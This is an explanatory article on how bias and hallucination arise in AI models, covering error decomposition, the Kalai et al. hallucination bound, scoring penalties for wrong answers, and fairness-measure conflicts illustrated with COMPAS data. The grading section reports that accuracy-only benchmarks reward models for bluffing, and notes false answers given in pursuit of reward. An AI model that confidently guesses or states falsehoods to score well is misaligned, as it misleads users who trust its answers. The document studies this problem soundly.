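# Bias and hallucination in AI models: how they arise, how they are tested and what reduces them

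## Systematic and random errors in AI models

AI models make two broad kinds of error, systematic and random. A systematic error recurs in the same direction when the model runs again on the same or similar input, while a random error changes or disappears when the model runs again on the same input. Group bias, where a model's outputs disadvantage people of a certain race or sex, is usually systematic, but many of the facts that chatbots invent are random errors. A test that finds one kind of error can miss the other completely, and a remedy for one kind can have no effect on the other.

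Wrong answers about a birthday are a good example of random errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

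An employer might score job applications with a model that takes five points off everyone from a certain postcode, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. Running the model again would not reveal the error, because the same people would lose the same five points. Repetition is more useful when a model guesses someone's birthday, since it can give different dates, which can't all be right.

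### How models learn and how they answer

The screening model is a classifier, a program that takes in a description of a case and outputs a label or a score. To build one, developers collect past cases with the answers attached, such as old applications marked "hired" or "rejected". An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so the same application gets the same score every time.

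A language model predicts the next word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, with the rest spread over other words. To write, the program draws a random number, picks a word in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts over with the longer text. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

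This drawing of words is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to choose a less probable word over the most probable one. A single word can change the answer considerably. Once the program has drawn "15" as the start of a date, for example, the rest of the answer has to continue from there.

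Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict each next word in billions of words of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to make the correct word more probable. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, along with unintended associations. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that is repeatedly trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with men.

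Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. They also train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

A language model can also work as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin describe asking the model for a sentence's sentiment and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". An employer could screen job applications the same way. The verdict will hardly ever change between runs if the software compares probabilities, but it can change if the software samples a written verdict, which gives the screening tool some of the randomness of the birthday question.

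### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is the difference between a model's average output and the correct answer. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense. This kind of bias need not involve social groups.

A model has group bias when its outputs or error rates differ systematically between social groups in ways the task does not justify. This can happen even when the model's overall statistical bias is zero. Suppose a credit model overstates one group's chances of repaying a loan by five percentage points and understates those of an equally large group by five. The errors cancel in the overall average, so someone who checks only that average will miss the bias. Researchers disagree about which differences a task justifies, because they measure fairness in several ways and the measures can conflict.

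The rules on unlawful discrimination vary by country and by activity, but many legal systems recognise two forms. The first is different treatment, such as rejecting a job applicant because of her race or sex. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and British and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. The second, called disparate impact or indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that doesn't mention race or sex shuts out one group far more often and the employer can't justify it. The postcode penalty raises a question of indirect discrimination, unless the employer chose the postcode to keep the minority out, which would be direct discrimination. A measured group bias can serve as evidence in such a dispute, but it doesn't decide the case.

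### What "hallucination" means

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model produces. In tasks such as summarizing, a claim that is missing from the source document is unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination even if it is true. The name is a loose metaphor, as Kalai and colleagues note that the error differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

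This definition does not depend on whether the statement recurs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) think the broad category includes different kinds of error that should be separated. In their example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call the wrong answers confabulations, meaning that they are both false and arbitrary because they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the sampling.

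Other errors look the same to a reader but have different causes. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or it may extend a pattern to cases where the pattern fails. Farquhar and colleagues also mention false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward. Errors like these can recur across runs. Semantic entropy, their measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, is designed to detect confabulations, and they say it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

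In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of error, by cause, in software that extracts facts from medical records. A term missing from the software's dictionary causes systematic errors, and adding it fixes them all. Novel misspellings cause random errors with no common root. Patterson and colleagues argue that hallucinated findings are a third kind, because the model generates them independently of what the record contains.

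Much of this disagreement comes from how people sort errors. A program with fixed rules will fail on the same odd misspelling every time it processes that record, so anyone who sorts errors by rerunning the input would call this one systematic. An invented finding may or may not recur when the same record is rerun, so by that test it could be either kind. Patterson and colleagues themselves advise developers to check whether errors vary with the wording of the prompt, the length of the input or the type of concept, which would make little sense if hallucinations had no systematic component.

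Policy documents tend to need to cover both bias and hallucination, however they classify them. One example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, a Chinese committee that Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls the country's most influential AI standards body. The framework lists six risks from models and algorithms. One is "bias and discrimination", which it attributes to the prejudices of the people involved and to poor datasets. Another is "unreliable output", its term for hallucination, which is untruthful or unreasonable content that a model presents as fact. The framework groups risks by type of harm, but the wording of these two entries overlaps, since the one on hallucination warns of "biased and misleading information". TC260 issued a second version in September 2025. It keeps the overall structure and adds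 the amplification of bias to a list of wider social effects, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to divide a model's error into a part that recurs and a part that doesn't:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here is meant in the statistical sense, as the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer. The classical approach is to retrain a model many times and see how the results vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead run one trained model repeatedly on the same task.

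Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered either 2 or 3. They don't report how often it gave each answer. If it gave each five times, the average answer is 2.5, which is 1.5 too high, so bias² is 2.25. Each answer is 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.25. The mean squared error is the sum of the two, 2.5, and 90% of it is systematic even though the answers varied.

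Most tests only mark answers right or wrong. The same sum works for these tests if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose two models each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions ten times, and each gets 30 of its 100 answers wrong. Model A fails the same three questions on every run, while Model B fails each question on three of its ten runs, in no particular pattern.

| | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
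|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 30 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

For model A, three questions have an average mark of 0, a full point short of perfect, and the other seven have an average of 1. Over ten questions that makes a bias² of 0.30, and nothing varies. For model B every question has an average mark of 0.7. It falls short by 0.3, which squared is 0.09, and the variance of marks that are 1 seven times in ten is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. (It may seem odd that model B has any bias at all. An average of 0.7 is still short of 1, so the bias term is not a simple count of repeated mistakes.)

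Models A and B would both score 70% on a leaderboard, but people who need a model's help usually have no answer key to check it against. If model B answers the same ten questions twice, its answers will typically differ on four or five of them. Model A gives the same ten answers every time, so repeating the questions doesn't help to separate its three wrong answers from the seven right ones, and finding the errors requires knowledge from outside the model.

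The remedies for the two kinds of error also differ. If we take the majority answer over the ten runs, model B gets every question right, because each right answer came up seven times, but model A still gets seven right. Hägele and colleagues observed the same effect in a real model when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias did not change.

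Hägele and colleagues call the last column of the table error-incoherence, a measure that is easy to misread because it can rise as a model improves. Suppose further training lets model A pass the three questions it used to fail on half the runs. Its wrong answers drop from 30 to 15, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 50%. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the measure gives results opposite to ordinary intuition.

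They also object, more basically, that varied answers need not be errors. A question may be ambiguous, so that different runs settle on different reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options. They point to an experiment in which researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, and a model would pick a given country only with a certain probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. Variation is therefore only a reason to look more closely. The three birthdays count as errors because all three were wrong.

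### Hallucinations that repeat and biased decisions that vary

Hallucination and group bias can each include both systematic and random errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that keep the same meaning in every sample drawn from a model. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more so. If that pattern holds generally, then as models grow, a larger share of their hallucinations will be errors that asking again cannot expose.

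A model's decisions can be biased even if they vary from run to run. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. It recommends an interview in 60% of runs when an application carries a man's name, but in only 40% when the identical application carries a woman's. Each applicant who is assessed once gets a partly random result, so a single rejection doesn't prove bias, because another run might reverse it. The gap between the two rates is systematic, but detecting it takes many runs or many applicants.

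## Mathematical explanations of hallucination

A model sometimes gets a birthday wrong because somebody published the wrong date and the model learned it, but mistakes in the training text can't explain all such errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from pretraining would still invent facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. They also argued that later training fails to remove these errors because the usual tests reward guessing.

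### Producing text and judging it

Any such proof must account for language models that never make errors. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only recites passages from error-free training text. But both are bad at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model hasn't seen. So Kalai and colleagues had to show that a model that matches those probabilities will make errors.

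They divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The two groups contain |V| and |E| texts. The training text comes from a source that produces each text with some probability p and never produces an error. Pretraining yields a base model, meaning one without post-training, which produces each text with probability p̂. Its error rate, err, is the sum of p̂ over all texts in E.

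Now imagine a different task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees one text at a time and has to label it "valid" or "error". Half of the texts come from the source, so they are valid, and the other half are a random selection from E. Any language model can do this job without further training. We look up the probability that the model gives to a text and label the text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, and "error" if it isn't. The share of texts that end up with the wrong label is err_iiv, and the theorem is:

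err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two totals for the texts to which the model individually gives a probability above 1/|E|. One total is the sum of the model's probabilities for those texts, and the other is the sum of the source's.

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. If the model gives a false text a probability above 1/|E|, the classifier wrongly accepts it. This mistake adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because that is the text's share of the test. The same text adds more than 1/|E| to err, which is more than twice as much.

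Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. If the source often produces such texts, a well-calibrated model must also put a lot of probability below the cut-off. Valid texts can't account for much of that probability. There are |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be on false texts.

To see what each term does, suppose the source always states one woman's birthday correctly. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses: the right date and "I don't know".

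| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The guessing model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The model that always abstains is no better as a classifier, but the bound does not constrain it because its δ is as large as possible, with all of its probability on a response that the source never gives.

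Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the developers could get a better score on the training objective by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Training should leave little room for such an easy improvement. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

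### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem, we need an estimate of err_iiv. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn one by seeing it. The estimate therefore depends on how often a question will concern someone whose birthday was missing from the training text. We can estimate this with a method from Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item from a source is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

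Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays were not in the training text. The classifier can do no better than a coin toss for those people. Even if it labels everything else correctly, err_iiv is at least 10%, half of 20%, and the theorem's factor of two brings the model's error rate to about 20%.

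The exact version for birthdays, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that state a fact found only once. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data.

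The birthdays that appear once in the training text are used to estimate how many other people the model never saw. The model may well have memorised the once-seen birthdays, so the result doesn't imply that it gets those wrong. The result also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

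Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem already accounts for them. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact, so a model that imitates them will abstain about as often as they do, but not necessarily on the facts missing from its own training.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstention. It also showed that the minimum error rate can't be much higher, because a calibrated program that memorises every fact it sees and makes up the rest at the right rate has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

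Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the idea in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained thousands of simple models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on samples of 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title and so on. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory permits a hallucination rate this far below the singleton rate because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Language models they fine-tuned on biographies showed the same upward trend.

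They then made some models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5% of it. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, with a clear reduction in six of the eight set-ups they tried. The result supports the strangest part of the theory, that a worse match with the source can mean fewer errors, and it is a reason to doubt the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. But Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied a lot with the type and size of model. They recommend the bound as a guide to direction, so it would be a mistake to read a particular chatbot's error rate off it. (The paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, the authors of the theory.)

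Even if calibration leads to errors, giving it up isn't enough to avoid hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation*. Their analysis focuses on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone won't eliminate the problem as long as the model keeps innovating.

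Their proof relies on a strong assumption from Kalai and Vempala that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly compute a sum it never saw. How far the assumption holds matters for getting new ideas from a model, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the rare-fact bound.

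### Poor models and bad data

Another reason a classifier might fail the Is-It-Valid test, besides missing facts, is that the model can't represent the rule that separates valid texts from errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the previous two. In their example, the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to give each option the same probability after both. The researchers proved that any trigram model will be wrong at least half the time on these prompts.

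The trigram model could reach that 50% error rate in two ways. If it always writes "his mind", it gets every sentence about a woman wrong on every run, which is a systematic error. If it picks each ending half the time, its errors are random. The theorem limits only the total error rate, so it covers both cases. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong birthdays vary if the software samples its answers and repeat if it doesn't.

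DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example of an error caused by a poor model. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out one letter at a time and counts reliably. This better procedure fixes the error without any new facts.

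Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and elsewhere, so few titles should appear only once, yet chatbots have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. This is plausible, but it means the singleton rate does not help predict one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

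The theory applies less directly to errors copied from bad data. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues give no separate proof for copied errors. They argue only that errors in the training text should push the error rate above the theorem's minimum. A base model would probably repeat a misconception often if thousands of people had repeated it online, because the model would assign that text a high probability. Post-training has reduced some errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories.

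### Why grading rewards guessing

The theorem does not rule out teaching a model to abstain during post-training. Such a model would no longer match its training data, so its δ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. They explain its persistence in finished chatbots by how developers score them.

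Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being right scores c points on average, while abstaining scores none, so a model scores higher on average by guessing even when its chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But on WildBench a fair answer with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6, while "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful.

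*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first answered the questions as written, then answered them again with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

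| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the note | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, with the note | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears when GPT-5-mini is also told to guess, which suggests that the lead came from o4-mini's readiness to guess rather than better knowledge. A leaderboard that reports only the first column would still rank o4-mini higher, which gives developers who care about that ranking a reason to prefer models that bluff.

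Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question itself. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 here, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.) A model whose chance of being right is c can then expect this many points from answering:

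c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

The average score from answering is zero when c, the model's probability of being right, is 0.75. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 and should abstain. A random guess at a birthday loses almost the full 3 points on average.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam used to have them. The more unusual part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a single model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, a harsh one favours models that abstain often and a mild one favours models that rarely do, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is right.

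Kalai and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As a precaution against hallucination, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The precaution lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised every model's score under a stated penalty of 1 point, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

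The precaution also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison isn't like for like, because in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

The trial is good evidence that scoring affects which methods look worth adopting, but weaker evidence that new scoring would produce more honest models, since nobody retrained a model on it. Telling the models the penalty didn't make them cautious enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The precaution also misses wrong answers that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

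Search tools let a model look up many of the rare facts it never learned, but they don't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". Searching may also not help a model that miscounts letters.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made the much more sweeping claim that no design or training method can free language models from hallucination. They argued this using computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute. Cossio explains in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) that the paper represents the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it gets, it still gives a wrong output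 for at least one input.

The proof lists all the models, at every stage of their training, and all the inputs. It then defines the correct output for the first input as something other than what the first model outputs, the correct output for the second input as something other than what the second model outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input, and a longer version of the proof makes each one wrong on infinitely many.

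The proof shows that some errors exist, but not how common they are. The "truth" it uses is constructed for the purpose and need not resemble anything that people ask about. Since each input has only one correct output, "I don't know" normally counts as a failure too. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. In their summary for OpenAI, they accept that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but they point out that a model can always abstain. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether abstaining, which isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, counts as an error.

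Cossio concludes from the proof that models need outside help, such as search tools and human checks. The advice is sensible but doesn't really follow. A model connected to a fixed database is still a program, so the same construction would defeat that too. Search helps in practice because users don't design their questions to defeat it.

Another reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the proof but disputes its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never make a mistake. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first 30 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly will fail about once in a billion questions. The paper proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of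 hallucination negligible, though it doesn't show that anyone could collect such data.

Other research examines what a model has to give up to avoid errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a program that is shown an endless series of valid sentences from an unknown language but is never told whether its own sentences are valid. They proved that the program can eventually produce only valid new sentences, even though it can't, in general, identify the language.

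A program that learns a language from examples may have to leave out some valid output to avoid producing invalid output. Suppose the "language" is a set of numbers, and the program has seen 4, 8, 12 and 16. The rule might be multiples of 4 or all even numbers. If the program sticks to multiples of 4, it will be right either way, but it might miss half of the valid numbers. If it tries 6, it might be wrong. With only these two candidates, a 6 would eventually appear in the examples if the rule were all even numbers. Harder cases have so many candidates that no finite number of examples can settle which is right. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. In Kalai and colleagues' summary of this work, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the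 full range of valid output.

In this setting there are no questions to abstain from answering, so the nearest equivalent is to produce only a narrow range of safe sentences. Feedback would help more. Kalai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Hanneke and others on a learner that can check whether a sentence is valid, for example by querying a human. This learner can minimise hallucination with a reasonable amount of data, although the computation may take far too long. A search tool that reliably confirmed or refuted a model's statements would provide similar feedback.

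*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that accepting more errors doesn't always allow more breadth. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which those two figures are the best that a program can do. If the figures are 10% and 30%, for example, a program that makes more errors still can't cover more than 30% of the language, and one that covers less still can't get its error rate below 10%. Unlike the computability proof, this result gives actual rates, but they apply to languages constructed for the proof. Nobody can yet compare them with a real model's errors in the way that Miao and Kearns did for the rare-fact bound.

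## Why fairness measures conflict

There are several reasonable ways to measure group bias. When two groups have different base rates, a model that does well on one measure will generally do badly on another, however carefully its developers build it.

### Three measures from one table

The best-known example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, compared the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as higher risk, which leads to these totals:

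| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

One measure of fairness is equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity. It requires the model to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS rated 59% of the Black defendants as higher risk and 35% of the white defendants, so it fails. (The impact ratio, which is common in employment cases, is one selection rate divided by another.)

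A different requirement, equal error rates, compares people who had the same outcome. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants without the outcome (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants without it (23%). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag. This rate was higher for white defendants, at 48%, than for Black defendants, at 28%.

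The third measure compares people who received the same prediction, to check whether a score means the same thing in both groups. A score is calibrated if the same share of each group goes on to have the outcome at any given score, such as 7. For a yes-or-no label, the usual check is precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. COMPAS had a fairly close precision for the two groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision, because one group may have more people at the very top of the scale.

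Other definitions apply to individuals rather than group totals. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group.

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, and that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk group, since more of them had a new arrest, but said that things look very different to a defendant with the wrong label. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the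 defendant's.

Both sides had calculated correctly, but they used different measures. A judge who sees "higher risk" on a form wants to know how often that label is right, which is its precision. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the false-positive rate, the chance of getting the label anyway.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings about COMPAS are connected. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Np of them have the outcome, and the model catches Np(1 − FNR). Precision determines how many false alarms come with these correct flags. If it is 0.6, there are 40 false alarms for every 60 correct flags, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by N(1 − p), the number of people without the outcome,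 gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.4 in both of two groups, each with 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
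| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The model has the same precision and recall in both groups, but more people in group A have the outcome, so the model correctly flags more people there and also produces more false positives. Group A also has fewer people without the outcome, so its false-positive rate is more than twice as high as the other group's.

The developers could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 0.17 and keep precision at 0.6, but then the model would have to miss 74% of the people in group A who have the outcome. Or they could accept error rates of 0.40 in both groups, but then a flag would be right 60% of the time in group A and only 39% of the time in group B. Chouldechova worked out the first option for COMPAS and found that it would have to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders to match the white false-positive rate at the white level of precision. She thinks it may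 be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

Moving a single cut-off for everyone doesn't solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with the same base rates as in the table, using a score that is calibrated by design. The error rates differ between the groups at every cut-off.

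Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score among people without it is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

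Two equations show the main idea of the proof. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both averages are the same in two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This simplifies to x + y = 1 for a group with a base rate of 0.5, and it becomes 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for a group with a base rate of 0.3. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges too.

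Researchers had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and proves that any two of the three measures conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is perfect or useless. This result applies to whole scores, and a yes-or-no label can still have equal selection rates and equal precision at one cut-off. The paper also proves that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair while the groups' data differ, because the model could always fail some further test. Its standard is very strict, since it counts every difference in the data as potential unfairness, even those a task might justify.

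### Accepting small gaps

These results are about exact equality, but *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners usually accept gaps of a few percentage points. The argument holds even when the two groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose a model correctly flags 275 of the 500 people with the outcome in group A and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 without it. In group B, it correctly flags 180 of 300 and wrongly flags 35 of 700. The false-negative rates are 45% and 40%, the false-positive rates are 10% and 5%, and precision is 85% and 84%, so every gap is about five points or less. But group A's false-positive rate is still double group B's, roughly the ratio ProPublica objected to.

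Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would satisfy all three measures within a tolerance. When base rates were close, as with employment among women and men in New York (44% and 49%), they found suitable selections of every size. For a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of about 4% for female students and 11% for male students, they found none. The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that fair selections often exist but not that a model could find them in advance. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions, and reports improvements on several measures at once with little loss of performance.

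Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that even approximate fairness requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. For COMPAS, the tolerance would have to be fairly large. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, a higher-risk label would be right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants.

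### Doubts about the base rates

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Courts want to predict reoffending, but these are rates of rearrest, and many offenders are never identified. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

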